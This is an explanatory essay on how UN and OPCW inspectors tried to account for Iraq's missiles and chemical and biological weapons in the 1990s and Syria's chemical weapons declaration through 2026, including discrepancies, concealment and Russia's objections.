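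UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, both about past programmes and about work that had continued while UNSCOM monitors were in the country. It had to revise conclusions it had given the Security Council. From then on, its inspectors looked for physical evidence or original documents before accepting a claim, and they went back to the destruction sites.

The farm documents were a selection from Iraq's records. Only about 200 of them concerned biological weapons, and many of those were reprints from foreign scientific journals. The missile papers included detailed production drawings but nothing on the final assembly of an Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Soviet Scud. UNSCOM inferred that Iraq still held the most important records, those of production and destruction. Kamel told Rolf Ekéus, then UNSCOM's head, that he had ordered the destruction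 of all the weapons in 1991, although that part of the interview became public only in 2003. His word alone could not prove that the weapons had been destroyed, because he had also directed the concealment.

UNSCOM now began investigating who had concealed things, where, and whether they were still doing so. It established that Iraq had kept importing parts for missile gyroscopes, which keep a missile on course, until November 1991. In 1993 Iraq had set up working groups to copy such gyroscopes. Iraqi officials said the samples came from an engineer who had kept a set at home as a souvenir. In July 1995 a middleman delivered more gyroscopes from abroad, and that October the government handed over more than a dozen that it said had turned up under an amnesty.

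The United Nations report raises the question of why Iraq would work on parts for missiles it claimed to have destroyed. Hidden missiles would explain the work, but so would a plan to build new ones after the inspectors left. The inquiry proved that Iraq was hiding tools, parts and intentions, but not that it was still hiding finished weapons.

### How inspectors count what is gone

Iraq's suppliers were UNSCOM's best source on what Iraq had acquired. The Scuds had a single known supplier, the Soviet Union, and its successor, Russia, gave UNSCOM the number of missiles delivered and the serial numbers of their engines. The company that sold Iraq turbopumps, which force fuel into a missile engine, also helped. Iraq said it had used up ten of the pumps in engine tests, but documents showed the pumps had reached Iraq six months after the first of those tests. Other governments did not answer,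 and UNSCOM never confirmed purchases of several thousand tonnes of the chemicals Iraq used to make chemical warfare agents.

Teams excavated the pits to count what Iraq had destroyed. An explosion can break one missile into hundreds of pieces, so the teams looked for a part that each weapon has only one of. They identified missiles by their engines and Iraqi-made warheads by an imported structural ring. By June 1998 they had surveyed and dug up every declared site that might hold warhead remains. They recovered enough to account for at least 43 of the 45 special warheads, but only 83 of the 107 imported conventional ones and between 170 and 180 of the roughly 200 that Iraq had made.

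Laboratories analysed residue on the fragments and found traces of anthrax spores on containers from at least seven warheads, although Iraq had declared only five filled with anthrax. Iraq then suggested that 16 warheads had held anthrax and five botulinum toxin, the reverse of its earlier figures. It offered no supporting documents, and the new version contradicted three years of statements by the men who had filled and destroyed the warheads.

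Aerial photographs helped inspectors check dates. Iraq claimed, citing a document, that 15 special warheads had arrived at Nibai, in the desert, on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that crews had destroyed them the next day. Butler showed the Council a photograph of the site taken on 9 July, with no warheads and no sign of demolition. Other photographs disproved Iraq's claim that it had destroyed several mobile launchers in July 1991. Iraq, which had coached witnesses to support the July date for six years, then changed the date to October. Inspectors did identify the remains of all ten imported combat launchers, five of which UNSCOM had destroyed itself. Iraq therefore no longer had the launchers, but it had lied about when it destroyed the others, apparently to hide that it had kept them for three months longer.

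Interviewing people filled some of the gaps left by missing records. UNSCOM conducted hundreds of interviews about the biological programme alone, usually with people whose names it had already found in documents, because Iraq was reluctant to produce others. Their accounts often contradicted the official declaration, even after the inspectors allowed for poor memory. These contradictions exposed errors in the declaration but seldom supplied reliable figures to correct them.

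### The missile account: 817 of 819

Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scud-type missiles with ranges above the permitted 150 kilometres. UNSCOM accounted for these missiles better than it accounted for anything else.

| What happened to them | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents; other sources for some firings |
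| Used in tests, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents; other sources for some firings |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; other sources for nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM watched |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; remains of 83 engines |

The six figures add up to 819. The excavators could not find the engines of two of the 85 missiles in the last row, and in November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 had been "effectively accounted for".

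Of the 817 missiles, inspectors watched the destruction of 48 and dug up the engines of 83, a total of 131. The other 686 are in the account because Iraqi papers recorded their use. Those papers were credible because Iraq had fired most of the missiles at other countries, which knew of the attacks. The starting total also came from the supplier, so Iraq could not hide a missile by leaving its delivery out of the declaration, and the engines were large, durable and numbered. Inspectors had all these advantages with few other weapons in Iraq.

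The account covered only imported missiles, but Iraq had also been trying to build its own. The inventory it supplied in 1995 listed seven Iraqi-made missiles in the army's possession. Iraq called them training missiles and said it had destroyed them with the 85 imported ones. Excavators had recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles but none from these seven. Iraq then said it had secretly removed them from the debris.

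UNSCOM tried to account for the engine parts too, and Iraq's explanation changed as the work went on. When excavators at one burial site found far less than the lists indicated, Iraq said that its crews had dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them. When the ingots did not account for all the missing parts, Iraq said that the rest was in rivers. In 1998 UNSCOM recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes that Iraq said it had dumped there.

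Since counting individual parts was no longer possible, UNSCOM tried to account for their total weight. By July 1998 Iraq said it had destroyed about 108 tonnes in total, of which 77 had been melted in the foundries. It presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than enough to account for the melted parts. But the foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time, and melting removes nearly everything that identifies an object. Only 24 of the ingots showed any trace of missile parts.

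UNSCOM eventually asked instead whether Iraq could have built a working missile at all. Experts who met in Baghdad in July 1998 judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a few engines, with difficulty, but could neither make gyroscopes nor assemble them from foreign parts. This approach was sensible, because a missing combustion chamber mattered less if Iraq could not have made a complete guided missile. But Iraq had kept some imported gyroscopes, so the experts' finding did not quite rule out a few home-made missiles.

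Scud fuel and oxidiser provided another indirect check, because Iraq had no use for them except in the banned missiles. A hidden stock of either would have suggested hidden missiles. Iraq said that it had destroyed 137 tonnes of the fuel and 407 tonnes of the oxidiser on its own, but it gave UNSCOM no documents to support this. In 1991 and 1992 it had said that the tanks at the destruction site were empty, but it later said that nearly half of them had been full. The roughly 50 missing conventional warheads also suggested that Iraq might still have missiles. None of this outweighed the evidence for the 817 missiles, but because of it UNSCOM could not say that Iraq had none left.

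### Shells, rockets and a disputed opening figure

Iraq declared that in January 1991 it had 127,941 munitions for chemical or biological use, some filled and some empty. UNSCOM sorted them by what Iraq said had happened to them afterward.

| Iraq's account | Munitions | UNSCOM's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Still there after the Gulf War | 56,281 | accounted for, within a counting error of several hundred |
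| Destroyed during the Gulf War | 41,998 | about 34,000 accepted; 2,000 empty ones uncertain; 550 filled shells unaccounted for |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 29,662 | about 13,660 accepted; 15,900 empty ones and 100 filled bombs unaccounted for |

The entries for the second group leave about 5,400 munitions uncategorized, which suggests that even UNSCOM had to count loosely in bombed storehouses. Its confidence was high for weapons that Iraq had presented to inspectors, lower for the second group, and lowest for those that Iraq had destroyed by itself.

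The 550 were artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which burns skin and lungs. Iraq said it had lost them shortly after the war and found no trace of them. It also argued that nobody needed to look for them because the mustard would have decayed long ago. UNSCOM could test that claim on a dozen mustard shells that inspectors had recovered from a former storage site. In April 1998, after seven years, their contents were still 94 to 97 per cent pure, so the 550 shells would still have been usable if they existed.

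But a shortage of 550 mustard shells was not much larger than the errors UNSCOM accepted elsewhere. Iraq had declared 13,000 other mustard shells, and inspectors counted 12,792, or 208 fewer. It had declared 6,880 empty rockets of one type, and they counted 7,305, or 425 more. UNSCOM attributed discrepancies of several hundred to the difficulty of counting large piles. It treated the 550 differently because Iraq had declared them as a separate lot and then could not say where they had gone. That was reasonable, given the harm the shells could do, but the number alone was poor evidence that anyone had hidden them.

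The 15,900 empty munitions were more numerous but less dangerous. According to Iraq, it had melted them all: 15,000 rockets, 600 bombs of an older type and 308 of a newer model, the R-400. Iraq showed UNSCOM ingots as evidence for the rockets and older bombs, but inspectors could not link them to any particular munition. It showed nothing for the R-400s. Inspectors could accept that many of the munitions Iraq had blown up were destroyed, because they could recognise the debris even where they could not count it. If Iraq had blown up the empty munitions instead of melting them, the gap might have been much smaller.

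All these figures depended on the declared total of 127,941. Iraq said that it had held more than 200,000 chemical and biological munitions over the life of the programme and had used or disposed of about 100,000 filled ones between 1982 and 1988. UNSCOM had never been able to verify that these were used or disposed of. In July 1998, UNSCOM's chief inspector found a document at Iraqi air force headquarters that listed the chemical munitions used in the 1980s and put the declared total in doubt. Iraqi officials took it from her and refused to return it, although the Security Council demanded it.

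According to the paper, Iraq used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it declared using. If Iraq acquired as many bombs as it said, it should therefore have had about 6,000 more left in 1991 than it reported. UNSCOM's table would not include those bombs, because it started from Iraq's own figure for what was left. According to the United Nations report, the paper invalidated the starting point of the whole chemical account.

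Other possible explanations were that the air force had failed to log some of its wartime sorties, or that the declaration had overstated production and use by the same amount, in which case there were no extra bombs. Checking either explanation would have required the paper and the squadrons' records. Iraq did not hand over the paper until the end of November 2002, when it gave it to UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

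Iraq acknowledged making 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX but denied ever putting any into a weapon, and said it had poured the last 1.5 tonnes onto the ground. Samples from the dump contained a breakdown product and a stabiliser of VX, which confirmed that some had been there but not how much. Laboratories then found breakdown products of nerve agents, VX in particular, on fragments of the special warheads. International experts who met in October 1998 concluded that this conflicted with Iraq's claim that the destroyed chemical warheads had held only alcohols, one of the two ingredients that Iraqi crews would have mixed to make the nerve agent sarin. The finding was serious evidence that Iraq had made a false declaration, but not that it still had a stock of VX, since the fragments came from warheads it had destroyed.

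### The food for the bacteria

UNSCOM could not draw up a balance for biological weapons. It had only one production report, for 1990, and Iraq acknowledged that its figures for how many bombs were filled with each agent were guesses. Iraq had declared 166 filled R-400 bombs, but lowered the total to 157 when it produced a few pages of an army officer's diary as the source. To reach the new total, it reduced the declared number of bombs filled with aflatoxin, a poison from mould, from 16 to seven.

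The inspectors therefore turned to growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Laboratories that test patients for disease need very little. Late in 1994 UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tonnes in 1988, far more than its civilian laboratories could have used. Iraq said the media were for medical diagnosis and produced papers showing deliveries to hospitals, but later admitted that it had "recreated" the papers. Evidence of this import, more than anything else, forced Iraq to acknowledge in July 1995, a month before Kamel fled, that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk.

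The growth media exposed the programme, but UNSCOM could not use them to determine its size. For each type of media, UNSCOM tried to compare imports with what Iraq had used, lost and still had. Iraq calculated how much it had used from the amount of agent it said it had produced, but it had almost no records of that production. The calculation therefore relied on the figure that UNSCOM was trying to check.

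The account for peptone, one of the nutrients, shows how this worked. Iraq declared 1,500 kg imported, 45 kg used to grow bacteria, 750 kg remaining and 705 kg lost or wasted:

1,500 − (45 + 750 + 705) = 0

Iraq's figures balanced exactly, and UNSCOM thought that Iraq had chosen the last one to make them balance. Most of the lost peptone had supposedly disappeared in a burglary at a school where the staff had moved their headquarters during the 1991 bombing. UNSCOM had reason to believe that nobody had stored any media there. It also knew of orders that Iraq had left out of its account, including one for 100 kg of peptone.

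Inspectors had destroyed 22 tonnes of growth media in 1996, but this did not establish the remaining figure either. Iraqis had opened most of the containers of peptone and yeast extract, some labels were wrong, and media from other sources had probably been mixed in. The inspectors' estimate of the peptone they had destroyed ranged from 200 to 470 kg, depending on how they read the labels, which was less than the 625 kg that Iraq's account implied.

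UNSCOM could not account for at least 460 kg of casein, 80 kg of thioglycollate broth, 520 kg of yeast extract and 1,100 kg of peptone. It estimated that the missing yeast extract alone was enough to produce over three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. Iraq could have made that much, but may not have, because yeast extract can also spoil, be used in ordinary work, or sit in a mislabelled drum. Still, UNSCOM had no reliable figures for production, filling or destruction, and wrote that it had no confidence that Iraq's biological weapons were gone.

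### Who had to prove what

In June 1998 UNSCOM tried to narrow the inquiry so that it could be finished. It gave Iraq a list of priority issues, nearly all about weapons, and set aside most questions about past research. By August Iraq had lost patience, or lost hope of getting the export ban lifted. It declared that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or report that Iraq had disarmed, and on 5 August it stopped cooperating with the disarmament inspections.

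Iraq's complaint had some merit. Inspectors had been in the country for seven years without finding a hidden stockpile, and each answer seemed to lead to another request. If Iraq really had destroyed both the weapons and the records, it could not produce the documents UNSCOM wanted.

UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose and UNSCOM the duty to verify. The United Nations report argues that reversing these duties would invite serious error, because Iraq controlled access to the most important information. UNSCOM also had reason to doubt that the records were gone. Iraq had repeatedly said that papers did not exist, and then inspectors found them or Iraq itself produced them. The air force paper had turned up only weeks before.

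UNSCOM had the stronger argument, based on both the text of the resolutions and Iraq's record. But its rule made no provision for a government that had disarmed and could not prove it. UNSCOM warned that if Iraq could not settle the priority issues, the lesser ones would become more important, so failing to find old papers would lengthen the list of questions.

A quarrel over espionage made cooperation even less likely. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied on information from governments, as the Council had intended. The United States supplied the most, including flights by U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. The inspectors investigating concealment also listened to Iraqi communications and visited the premises of the security services to catch officials moving documents. A foreign air force could use the same information to learn where Saddam Hussein slept and who guarded him.

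Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of the concealment inspections before resigning in August 1998, said that Washington had taken over the listening operation for its own purposes. Whether or not UNSCOM's leaders knew of the eavesdropping, the reports gave Iraq a motive for blocking inspectors other than hiding weapons. They also made past obstruction harder to interpret, since officials would have kept inspectors waiting at the gate whether they were guarding the president or a store of shells.

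The reports appeared after the inspections had ended. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and never returned.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons with advantages no inspectorate had had. It had more than a thousand staff in an occupied country, held captured archives and could question Iraq's former leaders in prison. Charles Duelfer, who led it from early 2004, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The group judged in its main report, in autumn 2004, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed and no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably the bulk agent, but the group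 could not document that the destruction was complete.

So even an occupying power could not fully account for Iraq's biological weapons. It changed its judgement because of other evidence. It found no factories in operation and no units trained or equipped to use such weapons, and the prisoners it questioned had little left to gain by protecting a secret. This evidence had weaknesses, since looters had stripped many sites before the group reached them and prisoners have reasons to please or mislead. But it was consistent across hundreds of interviews and many documents.

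Some of the munitions still existed. The Survey Group recovered a small number of old chemical rounds, and in 2014 the *New York Times* reported that American and Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. Some still held potent mustard and injured the soldiers who handled them. The rounds were left over in abandoned depots and scattered caches, and the government was not keeping them ready for use. UNSCOM had been right that the declared figures did not cover everything, but people had been wrong to assume that Iraq was hiding whatever it could not account for.

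Iraq could not account for weapons that, for the most part, it no longer had. One reason is that many of the figures had never been exact. Wartime units fired shells without recording them properly, suppliers delivered damaged goods, and Iraqi officials filled gaps in the declaration with estimates presented as facts. Iraq calculated that 5,650 tonnes of chemicals should have been left over from making its agents, but it declared only 3,915 tonnes remaining in January 1991. It blamed the difference on incomplete delivery and consumption records, leaks and spillage, which is plausible for a programme of that size but impossible to confirm.

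Iraq had also destroyed or corrupted the evidence that could have cleared it, for example by forging papers for its growth media. Once Iraq had admitted the biological programme, inspectors hoped to start from the stock it had transferred to the health ministry's supply company in 1991 and infer that any media missing by then had gone into making agents. But Iraq had drawn up the company's papers as a cover story, and in 1998 it said that some of the media had never left the factory, so the inspectors could no longer tell which entries described real drums.

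The government had other reasons for secrecy. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the skills to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which would explain the hidden gyroscopes and drawings. He also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for eight years, to keep believing that he might have chemical weapons. In 2004 he told his FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he feared the consequences of keeping inspectors out.

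Saddam's subordinates were afraid of him. UNSCOM had found live anthrax spores at a site where Iraq claimed to have dumped only killed ones, and it never got a consistent account of how and where Iraq had disposed of the rest. According to the Survey Group, scientists had poured away some of the anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991, and for years they did not dare to say so.

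## Questioning a declaration that keeps changing: Syria

In Syria, inspectors saw the declared chemicals before they were destroyed, which UNSCOM often could not do in Iraq. The dispute has been about what the declaration left out. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it repeatedly, usually after inspectors had found something it did not explain. The successor government amended it again in June 2026.

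### The declaration of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response, then agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate its chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October. Syria's full declaration never became public, but according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, OPCW documents showed that it covered 41 facilities at 23 sites. The OPCW now counts 26 declared locations. It lists 27 of the facilities Syria declared, originally or later, as production facilities.

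The convention sorts chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers the most dangerous agents and their key ingredients, category 2 covers other toxic chemicals, and category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment for using them. In 2013 the OPCW put Syria's declared stock at about 1,000 tonnes of category 1 chemicals, much of it the main ingredient of sarin, about 290 tonnes of category 2 chemicals, and 1,230 empty munitions.

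Ships carried the chemicals out through the port of Latakia in the first half of 2014. An American crew neutralised the mustard agent and the sarin ingredient aboard a converted cargo ship, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities. This is very strong evidence of disarmament for the declared items.

Even if each of the 1,230 munitions Syria declared could hold 200 kilograms, far more than most rockets or shells carry, together they would have held only 246 tonnes, about a quarter of the declared category 1 stock. Either Syria was keeping much more of these chemicals than it could deliver, or it had once owned many more munitions.

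### How the inspectors worked

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syria about such gaps. Its experts took samples at declared sites and had laboratories test them for chemicals that Syria had not said it handled there. They also interviewed people who had worked on the programme and asked for documents. When the team found an unexplained gap, discrepancy or inconsistency in the declaration, it opened what the OPCW calls an "outstanding issue". Syria could then offer an explanation, hand over documents or amend the declaration, and the team checked whether the new version matched the evidence better.

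Under this procedure, a government that wants to hide something can learn what the inspectors already know from their questions. If they ask about one agent at one site, it can admit to that and nothing more. An honest government with bad records would also have to correct itself many times, so the number of amendments is not in itself a sign of deceit. It matters more who finds the errors. Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021, and Al-Bab (2021) attributes the amendments to discoveries by the investigators. The total has since reached about 20.

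The team also needed Syria's permission to enter the country. From spring 2021, the government refused the team's lead technical expert a visa, and the consultations in Damascus stopped for almost two years.

### Nerve agent where Syria had declared none

Syria had declared that one of its production facilities never produced chemical weapons. The team gathered samples and other information about the facility from 2014 onward. In early 2021 the OPCW told its members that workers had made nerve agents there or filled them into weapons. It asked Syria to declare which agents and how much of each.

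Samples are strong evidence for this kind of question because some of the compounds that nerve agents leave behind have few other sources. Syria could have replied that contaminated equipment had come from another plant, but the inspectors would then have wanted to see records of the transfer. If the plant had produced nerve agent, Syria's production figure was too low, though the samples could not show by how much, and any material balance based on that figure was unreliable.

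Another issue began in September 2020, when the team sampled large storage containers at a declared site. The laboratories found an undiluted chemical warfare agent. This suggests that somebody had made the agent or kept it there, whereas a little residue might have arrived on second-hand equipment. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, told the Security Council about the finding in June 2021. The team had planned to discuss it at the next round of consultations, but the visa dispute prevented them from taking place.

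### Two thousand bombs

To explain the shortage of munitions, Syria said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them, Reuters reported in 2017. Inspectors could not confirm this.

The claim was plausible, because Syria was fighting a civil war and its air force could have dropped that many bombs within months. It was also very hard to check. Iraq's crews had buried their missiles in known pits, but the remains of a converted bomb would be scattered over some town that the air force had attacked. The inspectors would have needed workshop records of the conversions and squadron records of the flights.

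Two attacks in March 2017 are evidence against the claim. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which works out who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March. According to the team, the aircraft used M4000 bombs, a type Syria had built for chemicals. If the team is right, Syria still had sarin, or the means to make it, almost three years after the last declared chemicals left Latakia, and it had not used up all its chemical bombs.

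Chemical evidence supports part of this conclusion. After a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, a joint inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations had laboratories compare impurities in the sarin with those in the ingredient that Syria had surrendered in 2014. The impurities matched, which pointed to the same production process. Impurities can show where a chemical came from but not who dropped it, so the investigators relied on flight records, witnesses and bomb fragments to identify the attacker. Syria denied carrying out the attacks, and Russia rejected the findings.

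In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, to declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve every outstanding issue. According to the OPCW, Syria did none of these things.

### What inspectors knew before Assad fell

In 2024, 17 of the 24 issues the team had raised were open. According to the United Nations, they concerned undeclared research, the production or weaponisation of unknown quantities of chemical weapons, and large amounts of agents, ingredients and munitions whose fate nobody had fully verified. Later that year the OPCW opened two more issues, over possible full-scale development and production at two declared sites, bringing the totals to 26 raised and 19 open.

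Three years earlier, 20 issues had been open. The number of open issues is a poor measure of progress, because an active team opens new issues while it settles old ones. But the seven resolved issues are some evidence against Russia's charge that the OPCW was artificially keeping the case open, because a team that meant never to finish would have had little reason to resolve any.

While Assad's officials still controlled access to the sites, the technical work had shown that the declaration was incomplete and had linked undeclared activity to particular places and chemical agents. The inspectors had not established how much was missing or where it was, and they had not found a hidden store of munitions.

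### What the new government could offer

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa inherited Syria's duty to make an accurate declaration, but it had not run the weapons programme, and some of the people who had were gone. It could provide access and documents and let former staff talk freely.

The OPCW began visiting sites in March 2025. In June it moved the work of the Declaration Assessment Team into a new Office of Special Missions, together with the teams that investigate chemical attacks. One practical advantage is that an engineer who filled bombs may have useful information for both inquiries. The merger also means that the same office checks the declaration and assigns blame for chemical attacks, a task that Russia and China consider outside the OPCW's mandate.

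The OPCW reported in 2025 that, besides the 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activities. These are leads to investigate, and some of the sites may never have held weapons. *Syria’s Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, from the Israeli research centre Alma, notes that only four of the 19 sites inspectors had visited by November 2025 were declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, a small part of the list, and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them.

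The sampling was slow, and it took nine months to establish that one group of buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Inspectors first sampled the barrels in August 2025 and sent the Syrian authorities the results in January 2026. They took four more samples that month. Laboratories found a second agent in these, and Syria received that report in May 2026. The UK government told the Executive Council in October 2025 that there was also evidence of a nerve agent at a previously undeclared site.

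Documents arrived faster than the OPCW could read them. Inspectors collected more than 6,000 at the sites they visited. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes, and in March another three containing more than 7,500 pages. By November the total was over 100,000 pages, according to Raed al-Saleh, the minister responsible. The OPCW has to scan, translate and analyse the documents before it knows which ones matter. The page count is a poor guide to their value, as UNSCOM had learned in Iraq.

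### The missing cylinders

In August 2025, former chemical weapons experts told the inspectors about a site near Aleppo with 75 gas cylinders and large containers for chemical ingredients, none of which Syria had declared. The cylinders mattered because Assad's forces had used chlorine as a weapon. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, but the convention counts it as a chemical weapon when someone intends to use it as one. In January 2026, the OPCW's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring at least 35 people.

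The inspectors could not go to Aleppo at once because the area was dangerous. On 10 December the OPCW wrote to Syria again about the need to leave declared and suspected sites undisturbed. When its team arrived on 27 January, someone had emptied more than a dozen of the containers. The Syrian officials travelling with the team said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where they were. The next day the authorities said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. The OPCW reported that the team went to the scrapyard on 29 January and saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders.

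The army opened an investigation that was still under way in May. The explanation may well be innocent. Scrap metal is worth money in a ruined country, and a government trying to hide the cylinders would have had little reason to let its experts talk about them. China's delegate to the Security Council later referred to the "unauthorized destruction" of the cylinders and urged Syria to keep unrelated officials away from suspected chemicals. Whatever the reason for the loss, nobody can now count the 75 cylinders from a pile of scrap or test what was in them.

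Something similar had happened under Assad. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit al-Nasiriyah 1, a declared former production site, a month earlier. It added that the attack had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the site of a chemical attack on Douma in 2018. Inspectors had last seen these cylinders about 60 kilometres away and had asked Syria not to move them. In that case the government had a motive for losing them, because they were evidence in an investigation that blamed its air force. In both cases the inspectors knew where the cylinders were but had no seals or cameras to warn them of the move.

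### The bombs and rockets of May 2026

In early May 2026 an OPCW team went to several undeclared sites in the northern coastal area and central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, some chemicals and equipment, and thousands of pages of documents. Mohammad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW, said the searchers had found more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to a news report carried by Hit 96.7, a radio station in the United Arab Emirates. He credited Syrian teams that had worked with the inspectors for months.

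The munitions were empty. In September the American delegate told the Security Council that they included M4000 bombs, like those used at Khan Shaykhun, and Volcano rockets, like those used at Ghouta, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

The find gives some support to the inspectors' old doubts about the 2,000 bombs, since Syria had evidently not used or declared every chemical bomb it had. But it does not settle the matter, because even if all 42 aerial bombs that Syria later declared came from that group, they would make up only about 2 per cent of it. The rest may have been dropped on Syrian towns as ordinary explosives, as Assad's officials said.

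In June, Syria amended its declaration to add the empty munitions, a chemical used to make nerve agents, what would be its 28th production facility, and two storage facilities where the new government was keeping what the searchers had found. In July, the Executive Council approved arrangements for inspecting the stores, at al-Qutayfah and Homs, and a plan for verifying the destruction. In August, inspectors checked that the inventories matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of the 42 bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria.

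According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, told the OPCW's members on 24 November that at the start of that month a team had identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Two days later, Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical "missile" under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). It was probably one of the rockets found in May, since Arabic uses the same word for a rocket and a missile.

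After Assad fell, Syria restored access, handed over its papers, declared new weapons and regained its rights in the OPCW. None of this had reduced the list of outstanding issues by September 2026, when several members of the Security Council still gave the number as 19. The seven resolved issues had all been resolved before Assad fell. The May discovery confirmed that there was a gap in Syria's accounting and filled a small part of it. The UN's news service overstated the result in June when it wrote that the discovery "closes a long-standing gap", in an article carried by Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

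Finding weapons does not necessarily resolve an outstanding issue, because each issue is a question about Syria's account. To resolve the issue of the plant that had supposedly made nothing, the OPCW needs to know what workers made there, how much, and what became of it. The seventy empty munitions on the coast do not help much with that, but a production log might, and there may be one among the 100,000 pages. The list of issues could therefore stay the same for a long time and then shrink quickly, or the documents could add new ones.

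The change of government improved the evidence in a way that better laboratories could not have. For ten years the inspectors had mostly worked from samples and from papers that Assad's officials chose to give them, and could not search the country for a hidden store. They found one within 18 months of his fall, with help from Syrians who knew where to look. The earlier work was still useful because it gave the new government and the OPCW specific questions to put to former staff from the first day.

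### Russia's objections

Russia supports the new government's cooperation with the OPCW but disputes the OPCW's conclusions from it. Its delegate told the Security Council in June that those celebrating the May find should "cool their ardour", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. He accused the OPCW of assigning blame before investigating properly.

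Russia's most serious argument concerns custody of the evidence. The Russian Mission to the UN points out that armed groups held large parts of Syria during the war and that Western and Israeli aircraft bombed many military sites. In its view, nobody can reliably collect samples and documents from such places or show who has handled them. In September its delegate added that the militant group Islamic State had the skill to use chemical agents, and cited attacks on the town of Marea in 2015.

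Inspectors had no continuity of knowledge at the undeclared sites, meaning no unbroken record from seals, cameras or visits of what was there and whether anyone had changed it. A bomb found in 2026 may have been moved several times since it left the factory, and a document may have passed through many hands. A court trying a former officer would have to take these gaps seriously.

The argument does much less to weaken the finding that the declaration was incomplete. The convention requires Syria to declare the chemical weapons it has, whoever hid them. Armed groups are also an unlikely source for M4000 bombs, which have to be dropped from military aircraft. Rebels could have captured some at an air base and moved them, but Syria would still have owned them first and left them out of its declaration. Much of the older evidence also came from declared sites that Assad's government itself had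 shown to the inspectors. Russia would have to explain how rebels put an undiluted chemical warfare agent into the containers that the team sampled there in 2020.

Other governments answered Russia mainly by pointing to the find. The British delegate called it further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the international community, and the French delegate said it was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. They did not reply in detail on custody. The better answer is that it is hard to fake the combination of an interview that leads to a site, a munition of a known type found there, and a document that mentions both, even if any one of them might be doubtful. How far the May finds meet that standard will depend on what the OPCW publishes about them.

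Russia also objects to a decision of October 2025 that allows Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy chemical weapons quickly where searchers find them. It fears a precedent that would weaken the convention's ordinary rules. The argument for the decision is that leaking or unstable munitions can be too dangerous to move, and guarding them for months in an insecure area is also risky. But fast destruction makes it harder to verify that dismantlement is complete, as Iraq demonstrated. The OPCW says that any plan must include verification and preserve evidence of chemical attacks. The 42 bombs appear to have gone through the slower procedure, with a plan that the Executive Council had approved beforehand.

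### Mines, air strikes and money

In January 2026 Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, warned the Security Council that the work would probably be more complex than the removal of the declared chemicals 11 years earlier (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In 2013 the inspectors had a list of sites, most of them guarded by a functioning army. Now they have to visit places that may be mined and may turn out to contain nothing. On 17 March the OPCW's staff left Syria because of threats to several locations in the country, and did not resume visits until the security situation improved.

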